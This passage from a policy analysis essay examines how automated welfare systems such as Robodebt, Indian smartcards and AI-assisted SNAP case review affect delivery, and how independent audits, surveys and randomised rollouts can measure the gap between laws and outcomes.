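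The law requires states to use data they already have where possible, and AI can help with the rest. It can read a photographed payslip, match an employer's name that appears differently in two databases, or explain in plain language which document is missing. Fortuna Health, a start-up, sells software that guides people through Medicaid applications and renewals. Such tools could strengthen the link between law and coverage, but the number of forms completed would not show this, because many of those users would have managed without help. A state could test a tool by offering it to a random half of the people due for renewal and comparing how many eligible people in each half kept their coverage.

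### Robodebt

The Australian government used software to demand money from people who had received benefits in the past. Under the Social Security Act, how much unemployment benefit someone could receive in a fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight, but tax office income records usually covered a whole year. From 2015 the government used a method, which became publicly known as Robodebt, that spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

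Averaging annual income gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes. Suppose, with simplified rules, that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly receives $550 a fortnight in benefit for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, someone earning that amount is entitled to only $100. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, although she owes nothing.

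Staff used to investigate most such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. The new system sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, it calculated the debt from the average. The system used no AI, since its central calculation was a division by 26. Checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

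The scheme lasted more than four years. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, began ruling in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed these rulings nor changed its method, and since the tribunal did not publish them, few other people could rely on them. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. Days later, it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a council worker, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

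When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal sent to ministers said no new legislation was needed.

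The government's 2015 budget included the scheme and promised large savings. A researcher studying budgets could have recorded the scheme as a successful effort to recover overpayments, which many voters support. The department's figures would have appeared to confirm this, because they counted each false debt as money owed to the government. Only someone who compared the debts with people's payslips would have found the error.

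### Smartcards and food rations in India

*Building State Capacity* (2016), by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, provides the strongest evidence that automation can strengthen the link between rules and results. It evaluates a new way of paying people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. India guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid public work a year, but part of the money used to disappear before it reached workers. The state began issuing smartcards, which let workers identify themselves by fingerprint and collect their wages from a bank's agent in their village rather than from a post office. It agreed to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people.

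The three economists compared official payment records with what households said they had received. After two years, weekly earnings from the programme were 24 per cent higher in subdistricts with the cards, although official spending had not changed. About 18 per cent of the money went missing there, compared with 31 per cent in subdistricts without the cards. If extra spending went missing at the same rates, workers would receive 82 of every additional 100 rupees with the cards, up from 69 without them. The cards also got wages to workers sooner, and about nine in ten workers who had used them preferred them to the old system.

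Only about half of payments used the cards by then, and officials could still pay people who did not have one. This may have limited the gains, but workers with a missing card or an unreadable fingerprint did not have to lose a week's wages. The trial cannot show exactly how much of the improvement came from the fingerprint checks and how much from moving payments to the village.

A second trial, in the state of Jharkhand, tested a stricter system. The state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, India's national identity database, when families bought subsidised grain from licensed dealers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomised the introduction of the check across an area with 15 million beneficiaries and reported the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020).

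The checks alone did not reduce leakage. A dealer could still scan a customer's fingerprint, record a full ration and hand over less. But the checks cut benefits by 10 per cent for people who had not registered an identity number with the programme.

In 2017 the state also began using dealers' electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send them. If a dealer received 100 sacks a month and recorded sales of 80, the state assumed 20 were left over. After five months it would expect the dealer to have a full month's supply in stock and could send nothing. Dealers who had already sold the surplus illegally then had no grain for their customers. Leakage fell sharply after this change, but so did the amount families received. The change was not randomized in the same way as the checks, so the evidence for its effects is weaker.

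### Which measure would have noticed

A measure based on laws or budgets would have missed most of what happened in these programmes, whether good or bad.

| Programme | Laws and budgets | The agency's own records | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR | Coverage rules unchanged | Requests approved, refused and delayed | Fewer procedures, with unknown effects on health |
| Florida Medicaid | Longer coverage for new mothers | Closed cases | Eligible mothers losing insurance |
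| Robodebt | Benefit law unchanged, savings in the budget | More debts to recover | People who did not owe the money |
| Andhra Pradesh smartcards | Spending unchanged | Official payments unchanged | Workers receiving more |
| Jharkhand rations | Entitlements unchanged | Less grain sent to dealers | Less theft and smaller rations |

Florida is the simplest case of decoupling, because the law changed but the glitch kept some mothers from receiving what it promised. The failure in Australia was different. What people had to pay changed although the benefit law did not, but elected ministers had approved the scheme and some voters may have wanted a crackdown. None of these studies measured what would have happened if public opinion had been different, so they are evidence of how decisions lead to results, but not of voters' overall influence.

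The programmes that harmed people penalised them when the software lacked information. Australians without old payslips acquired debts, and families in Jharkhand whose identity numbers were not on file lost grain. In Andhra Pradesh, officials could use the old method instead. Financial incentives mattered too. The smartcards were meant to get wages to workers, while Robodebt was meant to save money, and WISeR's contractors earn more when Medicare pays for fewer procedures. Five programmes in three countries are too few to prove a general rule, but researchers choosing which automated programmes to check first could reasonably start with those that require people to prove their case and reward someone for refusing them.

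Broad statistics on living conditions would have been of little use in most of these cases, because Florida's mothers and Medicare's back-pain patients are small parts of large populations, and many other things affect their health. The most useful evidence came from the delivery stage, where people outside the agency could check what individuals had received against what the rules allowed. Regular audits of a random sample of decisions, like those behind the error rate for American food assistance, could provide such evidence without waiting for a lawsuit.

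The smartcards are an exception. In a later study, the three economists found that the cards had raised the earnings of poor rural households by 14 per cent and reduced poverty by 26 per cent. Measuring only programme payments would have missed most of this benefit, because about 86 per cent of the extra income came from outside the public work programme, mainly because private employers raised wages and hired more people once public work became a better alternative.

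Independent checks can also improve delivery. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana gave nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers, mostly by cheque. Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and Jeffrey Weaver had officials in randomly chosen areas told that farmers would be phoned and asked whether they had been paid. This reduced the number of farmers who never received their money by 7.8 per cent, at a cost of 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered.

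## Whether actual conditions can be measured reliably

Researchers who prefer to measure decisions often distrust figures on living conditions. These figures tend to appear months late and leave some people out, and the government that publishes them may want them to look good. Laws are easier to check, although governments can game them too, as in the "reform illusion" that Kaufmann and Kraay describe.

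### Economic growth seen from space

Governments want high economic growth, and most of them calculate the figure themselves. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested whether dictatorships exaggerate their growth more than democracies do. He compared the growth that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with changes in their night-time light, as recorded by satellites. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and governments cannot alter the satellite readings.

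The test depends on an *elasticity*, here the percentage by which gross domestic product (GDP) rises when light rises by 1 per cent. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(GDP) = b × ln(light) + c × autocracy + d × autocracy × ln(light) + country and year effects + error.

A full democracy scores 0 for autocracy, so its elasticity is b, and each step towards dictatorship adds d to it. The country effects absorb lasting differences between countries, and the year effects absorb changes that affect all of them, such as a new satellite. If all governments were equally honest and growth produced light in the same way everywhere, d would be zero.

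Martinez found that if 10 per cent more night-time light goes with 3 per cent more reported GDP in a democracy, it goes with about 4 per cent more in an autocracy. He concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a country that grows by 2 per cent a year and reports 2.7 per cent. After 20 years, its economy would look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

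The elasticity might be higher in autocracies because their growth produces less light, rather than because their governments lie. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2018), checked for differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the capacity of statistical offices, and none explained the result. The gap was also wider when governments had more to gain by exaggerating, such as in the year before an election. Martinez said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can verify, but not trade, which other countries also record.

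Night lights are only a rough guide to growth, however. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, point out that the satellites take their readings at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, so they miss the extra light from a diner that starts staying open until 9 p.m. In one experiment, researchers set up a bank of 1,000-watt lamps in the wilderness, and a satellite detected it on only half of the nights. Changes in light mostly reflect newly lit areas, such as suburbs, and in developing countries the elasticity can be ten times as high in cities as in the countryside. A dictatorship that reported its growth honestly could therefore look dishonest if that growth was mainly urban. Martinez's check for urbanisation makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

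Martinez also has to assume that the elasticity in democracies would hold in autocracies if they reported honestly. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Comparing places within countries, it found that economic activity rose roughly in proportion to light in Italy and the United States, but by considerably less in Indonesia and Kenya. It recommends calibrating the lights locally against official figures, but this doesn't help in a country whose official figures are in doubt.

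The same problem affects a study that seems to contradict Martinez. In 2017 three economists reported on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that China had probably not overstated its growth since 2012. They built a growth index from bank loans, electricity and rail freight, and used night lights to decide how much weight to give each. But they also set the index to match official growth before 2012, so if China had always exaggerated by the same proportion, the index would be exaggerated too. *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe, 2021) found no sign that poor countries manipulate growth figures more than rich ones, but did not compare autocracies with democracies.

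Martinez's estimate is good evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average, but it is a poor way to correct one country's figures for one year. It also provides little evidence about elected governments, whose figures the press and opposition can challenge. Those checks help, but they did not prevent years of misleading statistics in American food assistance.

### Goodhart's law and the food-assistance error rate

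The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but *Goodhart's law* now refers to the more general claim that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. Reviewers estimate its payment error rate by checking a random sample of cases and adding overpayments and underpayments together. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) put the rate at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Most of these errors are honest mistakes rather than fraud.

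The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, most states with an error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost, depending on the rate. But the rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly refused or removed. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, notes that a separate rate covers these mistakes and carries no comparable penalty.

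A hypothetical example shows what this rewards. A state pays 100,000 entitled households an average of $200 a month, or $20 million in all. It pays 80,000 of them the right amount. The other 20,000 have irregular earnings, and the state pays them $100 too much or too little, equally often. These errors total $2 million, an error rate of 10 per cent. The state then demands more documents from the 20,000, and half of them lose their benefits because they don't supply them.

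| | Before the stricter checks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Benefits paid each month | $20 million | $18 million |
| Payment errors | $2 million | $1 million |
| Official error rate | 10% | 5.6% |
| Error rate if wrongly lost benefits counted | 10% | 15% |

The state no longer has to pay its 15 per cent share, which would have been $3 million a month, and 10,000 entitled households have lost their food assistance.

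Something like this may be happening in Arizona. Fortune (2026) reports that enrolment there fell by 55 per cent in the year to April 2026, the largest drop in the country, and that the state said extra verification had created "real barriers for applicants". The number of workers who review eligibility had fallen from 1,370 to 880 in a year, and 18,000 of the 54,000 applications in progress were taking more than 30 days (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Interviews by ProPublica suggest that the state denied people who qualified.

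Some of the people who left the programme had lost their entitlement, because the law that introduced cost-sharing also widened SNAP's work requirements. But those requirements apply in every state, and enrolment nationwide fell by only 8 per cent between July 2025 and January 2026, compared with 47 per cent in Arizona. A state official told the Arizona Capitol Times in May 2026 that Arizona had moved faster than other states to tighten its screening. No published figure shows how many of the more than 400,000 people who left still qualify. The complaint about late data is justified for the error rate. The latest rate covers the year to September 2025, and much of the drop in enrolment came later, so it is too early to tell whether the rate has fallen.

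The rules create a second odd incentive. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) explains that states with an error rate of at least 13.34 per cent get more time before they must pay. A state at 13 per cent would owe its share from October 2027, while one at 14 per cent would owe nothing for at least another year.

### AI case review

Several states now use AI to find errors before they affect the rate. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan's system reviewed 17,500 cases before approval in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 per case. Nevada bought software that gives each case a risk score. In its first two months, the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments. Caseworkers still make the decisions in both states.

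Such a system could help claimants, for example by catching a misread payslip that would have cost a family half its benefit. But when it flags a case, the caseworker may ask for more proof, and many people never complete that process. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants are denied for not completing the procedure rather than for being ineligible. Nevada says its system has not caused wrongful denials or delays. Michigan has not disclosed how often its system flags a correct case, and the American Civil Liberties Union has asked the state for evidence that the system works, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

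A state could settle much of this by hiding the flags from caseworkers in a random half of flagged cases, then comparing the two halves on both payment errors and the number of eligible households that received nothing. Comparing only the errors would repeat the flaw in the official rate, which leaves out those households.

### When an agency reports on itself

State employees do the first review of SNAP cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of them. States used to earn bonuses for low error rates and could face penalties for high ones. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General found that states had used consultants and review committees to explain away individual errors instead of improving their decisions, and that the official error rate was therefore too low.

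The national SNAP payment error rate fell from 5.01 per cent in 2008 to 3.66 per cent in 2014, at least partly because states changed how they counted errors. Eight states reported rates of 1.16 per cent or less in 2014, and Agri-Pulse found that seven of them had been clients of the same consulting firm. Wisconsin, which had hired the firm to review its error cases, later agreed to pay nearly $7 million to settle false claims allegations, according to the Department of Justice. USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, suspended the annual figures after finding problems in 2014. The next national rate it published, for 2017, was 6.30 per cent.

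Automated decisions can distort statistics even if nobody is trying to. Michigan's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, it concluded that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. Counting all of those findings as fraud would have overstated it about fourteenfold.

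A second program may not catch the first one's errors. Suppose the housing benefit software cannot read handwritten rent receipts and wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 claims for lack of proof. If the agency audits the refusals with software built on the same model, the audit may misread the same 50 receipts and report no errors. A reviewer who telephoned the tenants would find all 50. Vendors have begun to offer software that both finds errors and calculates the error rate, and SAS, which supplies Nevada, advertises that its product can do both for a state. Such software is useful for managing an office, but the published error rate should come from reviewers who collect their own evidence.

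### Checks from outside the agency

The SNAP review has faults, but its random selection of cases is a great strength because a state cannot pick its best work for inspection. An audit of the housing benefit could also select cases at random, but give refusals as much attention as payments and use reviewers who do not work for the benefits office.

Auditors see only people who applied, and the files may not show how the office treated them. Test applicants can reveal that treatment. Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick (2017) emailed American public housing offices with questions about applying, using names that suggested different ethnic backgrounds. Officials replied equally often to Black and white applicants, but they were 20 percentage points less likely to greet Hispanic applicants by name. Submitting a full test claim requires official permission, since a false claim is normally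 a crime. GAO has that authority, and in 2014 it obtained subsidised health insurance for 11 of 12 fictitious people. Researchers could also test software with pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as whether the lease is typed.

Household surveys can also find people who never applied, provided that the agency does not run the surveys itself. Evidence from China suggests that this independence matters. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) studies survey teams that the national statistics bureau appointed in some counties and shielded from local officials. After 2009, the gap between reported growth and growth in night light narrowed in those counties compared with others. Surveys have their own errors, though. Bruce Meyer, Wallace Mok and James Sullivan reported in 2015 that large American surveys were missing a growing share of food-assistance payments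 because respondents did not report them, so it is worth comparing survey answers with payment files where the law allows it.

None of these checks shows what a policy caused, because that requires comparing places that have the policy with similar places that do not have it yet. Andhra Pradesh made such a comparison possible by introducing its smartcards to areas in random order. Medicare's WISeR pilot allowed a rougher comparison, because officials chose the six states rather than selecting them at random.

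Finally, researchers can measure how much of a single decision's benefit reaches the people it was meant to help, as Reinikka and Svensson did with Uganda's school grants.

### A measurement plan for the housing benefit

The plan below would apply these checks together to the rise in the housing benefit from $400 to $500, covering one country for several years.

| Stage | What to record | Source | How often |
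|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The benefit people want, in dollars, and the extra tax they would pay to reduce arrears | Independent poll | Every six months |
| Enacted decision | Legal rate, income limit and appropriation | Statutes and budgets | At every change |
| Delivered output | Payments, refusals and waiting times, plus changes to the software and its fraud cutoff | Agency files | Monthly |
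| Delivered output, checked | Wrong payments and wrong refusals | Outside audit of 200 payments and 200 refusals, with some test claims | Quarterly |
| Actual condition | Share of tenants in arrears, amounts owed and evictions | Household survey and court records | Quarterly, with court records monthly |
| Outside causes | Unemployment and rents on new leases | Statistics office | Monthly |

The household survey can also be used to estimate how many people qualified for payments. The agency knows how many people it paid but not how many qualified, and nobody can calculate the average payment per qualifying household without that second number.

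If a fifth of refusals are wrong, a quarterly audit of 200 refusals will estimate that share to within about 5.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a doubling. A full year of audits narrows the margin to about 3 points. Changes in rent arrears are harder to measure. Suppose 12 per cent of tenants are behind on their rent and the higher benefit lowers this by two points. To estimate the difference to within one point, a survey would need about 8,000 tenants in districts with the increase and 8,000 in districts without it, and more if tenants in the same district resemble one another. Supporters of measuring decisions are right that good data on conditions cost much more than a list of laws.

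The government would introduce each increase in randomly chosen districts first, so that the others could serve as a comparison for six months. In the invented figures below, the first row shows the effect of an earlier increase, and the other rows show four possible results of a later one.

| Explanation | Rise in legal benefit | Rise in average payment | Effect on arrears | Arrears in waiting districts |
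|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier increase, for comparison | $100 | $80 | −2 points | 12% |
| Decoupling in the benefits office | $100 | $30 | −0.75 points | 12% |
| Decoupling in the housing market | $100 | $80 | None | 12% |
| Outside shock | $100 | $80 | −2 points | 15% |
| Voters want a smaller increase | $50 | $40 | −1 point | 12% |

In the benefits office case, each extra dollar the law provides now brings tenants 30 cents instead of 80. The audit and the software records should help explain why. They might show, for example, that wrong refusals rose just after someone lowered the fraud cutoff. If payments have not fallen but arrears do not respond to them, researchers should look at rents.

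An outside shock such as a recession raises arrears everywhere, but the difference between the two groups of districts remains, because the slope stays the same and only the noise grows. If voters want less, polls should shift before the law changes, and each dollar in the law should achieve as much as before. Real cases will often combine several causes, since a recession can also bring in more claims than the office can handle. Decoupling seems a sensible description only if the effect falls by more than the margin of error and the drop appears again at the next increase.

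### What the plan would miss

A tenant who loses her home drops out of a survey of tenants, so if the office wrongly refused thousands of people and landlords evicted them, the share of tenants in arrears could fall. The plan includes a count of evictions for this reason, but many people leave before a landlord goes to court, and others rent a room without a lease and don't appear in any record.

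If landlords raise rents across the country because they expect the higher benefit to reach every district soon, arrears will rise in both groups, and comparing the districts will make the benefit increase look more successful than it is. Six months is also too short to show whether secure housing improves children's health or schooling.

Officials may change their behaviour once they know what the auditors look for. Secret test claims make this harder, but if the legislature tied the office's funding to its audit results, Goodhart's law would apply to the audit too.

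The plan is weakest on the link between voters and the law. One country changes its housing benefit perhaps once a year, and public opinion may hardly move between changes. The polls could therefore show that a law followed a shift in opinion, but not that it depended on the shift. Estimating that dependence would require data from many cities that set their own benefits, or data on many other policies.
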